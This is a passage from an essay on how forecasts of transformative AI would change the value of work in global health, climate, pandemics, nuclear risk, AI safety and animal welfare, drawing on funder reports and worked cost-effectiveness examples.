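Animal advocates may have more reason than people in global health to focus on a future with transformative AI. One reader of *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* argued that a future without it looks bleak for animals, because persuading people to stop eating them is so hard, while trends in human health look much better. That makes a future with transformative AI more attractive for animals by comparison, but doesn't show that advocates can improve that future.

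### Global health and development

Bed nets and routine vaccines protect people within days or weeks, so an early transition leaves most of their value intact, as long as the years people live afterwards still count. Schooling loses more of its value because its benefits come later. If it raises a child's earnings for 40 years, starting in ten years' time, it is worth about 27 years of higher earnings at a 1.4% yearly obsolescence rate, nine at the 5.6% that fits Ord's median, and only about three and a half at 10%.

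The 1.4% comes from GiveWell, which evaluates charities and recommends mostly global health programmes. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a 2022 post, quotes it as the part of GiveWell's discount rate that covered catastrophes, political instability and major economic change, and argues that the rate should include a larger allowance for AI. Raising the rate would lower the value of schooling much more than that of nets. But applying the full risk of a transition to either could be a mistake, since AI might take years to reach the poorest countries.

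New teaching tools might produce results sooner. Another reader of Häberli's post cited an estimate by Founders Pledge, which advises donors, that an app teaching children to read and count does about 11 times as much good as giving cash to poor people. If that good comes largely from higher earnings in adulthood, the transition could still interrupt it. Häberli also advised evaluating the possibility that AI teachers might soon be better than any human teacher.

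Policies that speed up economic growth usually pay off over decades, and AI could make them either unnecessary or more urgent. Mousa (2026) describes both possibilities in *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, a call for proposals from Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. AI might cause explosive growth that makes it possible to end poverty quickly, though the gains might not reach the poor. Or it might automate the remote work that poor countries sell abroad and draw factories back to rich countries, removing a step that other countries used to escape poverty. In that case, advising a government to build up its call centres would do harm.

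Mousa's call also suggests that an early transition does not always favour quick work. If AI compresses decades of medical discovery into a few years, the main obstacles will be testing, approving and distributing the new treatments. Clinical trial sites and competent regulators take a long time to build, so a funder who wants poor countries to have them by then may need to start now. Inventing new vaccines, for example, might become a poor use of charitable money, while building trial sites became a better one.

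Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) puts this programme at $10 to 30 million. The programme excludes projects that only use AI in health, education or farming, which Coefficient Giving supports through its regular grants. In *AI for Health*, Emerson, Kudymowa and colleagues began a review of such projects in late 2025 with a set of 258 organisations that were using AI in health care, to find where AI could make more than a small difference. A donor can use this kind of review to choose a tool for a clinic, but not to decide whether to fund clinics or schools if AI is about to transform the economy.

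Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to existing health programmes recommended by GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Its main reason is that it expects other donors to give far more in future and use up the best opportunities, so it wants to save lives now, while this is cheaper. Its secondary reason is that if transformative AI goes safely, the world could become so much richer that global health needs less charity, so a fixed sum should be spent sooner. Two of its senior staff disagree about when transformative AI will come, and the funder calls the implications for global health "more nuanced" than simply spending faster.

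The increase is good evidence that a large funder takes the possibility seriously, but weak evidence that AI has changed which programmes the funder prefers. Coefficient Giving chose GiveWell's recommendations partly because they can absorb a lot of money quickly with little extra administration. One recent grant funds vaccination teams for Congolese communities where children have received few or no vaccines. Another funds an antibiotic for infants in Burkina Faso that cut child deaths by about 14% in a large trial. Both programmes happen to be quick, so they would look good under the near-term argument too.

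Spending faster means funding less cost-effective grants. Coefficient Giving used to require health grants to save a year of healthy life for about $50, and will now accept $100. It also hopes the extra money will help charities grow enough to use future donations well, but this growth will only be useful if those donations arrive. *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), published in September, announced that Coefficient Giving was extending the faster spending to its whole health and wellbeing portfolio for 2026 and 2027.

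GiveWell is growing quickly as well. It had committed over $400 million by the middle of 2026, about as much as in all of 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Its researchers also use AI to look for weaknesses in their own reports. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2026) found this worth about 75 minutes of staff time per report in some cases, but did not expect it to change many grants. This finding concerns AI as a research tool, so it has no bearing on whether transformative AI would make a grant obsolete.

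### Climate change, pandemics and nuclear war

A reader of Häberli's post made the case for moving from slow to fast measures in each of these causes. In climate change, this means concentrating on disasters that could happen in the next couple of decades, such as extreme weather on several continents at once or the collapse of a major North Atlantic current system. Adapting to such events would become more important compared with cutting emissions, because carbon dioxide does much of its damage long after it is emitted, and a transformed world might have better ways to deal with it.

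Most methane in the atmosphere breaks down within about a decade, so cutting it slows warming much sooner than cutting carbon dioxide does. A donor who accepts the near-term argument could therefore shift towards funding methane cuts without leaving emissions work.

For pandemics, the reader would put less into building the research field and fitting buildings with air filters or germ-killing ultraviolet light, and more into early warning and ways to protect people quickly after an outbreak. But AI may also make engineered pandemics more likely, and protection already in place when that risk peaks could be worth more than a plan to respond afterwards. Filters can also remove germs that nobody has identified yet. The time needed to equip a few important buildings matters more than the time needed to equip them all.

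For nuclear war, the reader favoured reducing tensions caused by AI and preparing to survive a war over large cuts in arsenals. An invented example shows how soon the transition has to come for this to be right. Suppose the risk of war is 0.5% a year. A treaty would halve it after ten years of negotiation, while a better crisis hotline would cut it by a fifth after two. Over 50 years with no transition, the treaty prevents about twice as much risk as the hotline. With an obsolescence rate of 5.6% a year, it still prevents about 1.5 times as much. The hotline is better only if the rate is above about 11% a year, which means an even chance of a transition within about six years.

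For catastrophes, the length of the delay matters more than how long the protection lasts. People who survive 2029 because a hotline prevented a war will still be alive in 2035, even if the hotline is obsolete by then. A war or pandemic could also change how the transition goes, for instance by making governments less willing to cooperate on AI. Under premise 3, neither effect counts, which makes the premise harder to accept for catastrophes than for corporate pledges.

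### AI safety

If nobody can influence transformative AI, most AI safety work is pointless. An animal charity that gives up on influencing it can still install stunners, but a research group that studies how to keep advanced AI under control has no similar alternative. Making today's AI systems less likely to harm their users would still be a near-term benefit, but it is a small part of what most people in the field hope to achieve.

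It is therefore inconsistent to refuse to lobby a developer about animals because nobody can influence AI, but then give to AI safety because the stakes are high. The two causes may still differ in their chances of success. Developers need to control their systems, so they have a commercial reason to adopt useful safety research, while few customers would pay more for a model that takes animal welfare into account. But far more people already work on AI safety, so one more person may add less. DiGiovanni's estimates for AI control also suggest that some safety work could do harm.

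The doubt is especially strong for people who would have to retrain. A first-year college student who replied to Häberli saw a 25% chance that AI could do AI research by itself by 2040. Moving into AI safety would mean rushing through a degree and probably needing a doctorate, and might leave the student with shallow skills if AI took longer. The student preferred to plan for AI arriving late, and to switch if cautious forecasters came to expect AGI before 2040 or a government declared an emergency. Either signal might come too late for someone who needs several years of training. The plan would work better if the student learned some useful skills now.

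Accepting premise 1 would give someone already in AI safety a reason to leave. One commenter who worked in the field said they would otherwise work on animal welfare projects that produce results within five years. Jesse Clifton's move to grantmaking for animals was similar.

### Rankings between causes and within them

The near-term argument changes the ranking between causes most when nearly all of a cause's value lies after the transition. Someone who concludes that nobody can influence AI could move AI safety from first place to last. Wild animal science would fall too, unless researchers found more ways to help animals soon. Growth policy would probably fall below bed nets and vaccines, though many people would call that a change within global development rather than a change between causes.

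A cause can keep its priority if it includes effective work that gets results quickly, because donors can switch to that work without leaving the cause. Farmed animal welfare, global health, and pandemic and nuclear risk are all in this position to some extent. Climate change may be in a weaker position if adaptation and methane cuts achieve less per dollar than the slower measures they would replace.

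The argument is much less likely to change how someone ranks farmed animals against people. Grilo estimated that shrimp stunning was about 64,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, and that it would lose only half its value if the world were certain to end in ten years. Anyone who accepts that estimate will favour shrimp stunning whenever the transition comes. People who prefer bed nets probably give a shrimp's suffering far less weight, and AI forecasts give them no reason to change that.

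For a donor who is close to indifferent between the nets and the stunner, a forecast of an early transition could favour either one, depending on how the donor counts the years after the transition. If those years count for nothing, an early transition removes more of the value of saving a life than of the value of a stunner, which favours the stunner. If they count in full and the person is likely to survive, saving a life keeps nearly all its value, and the same forecast favours the nets.
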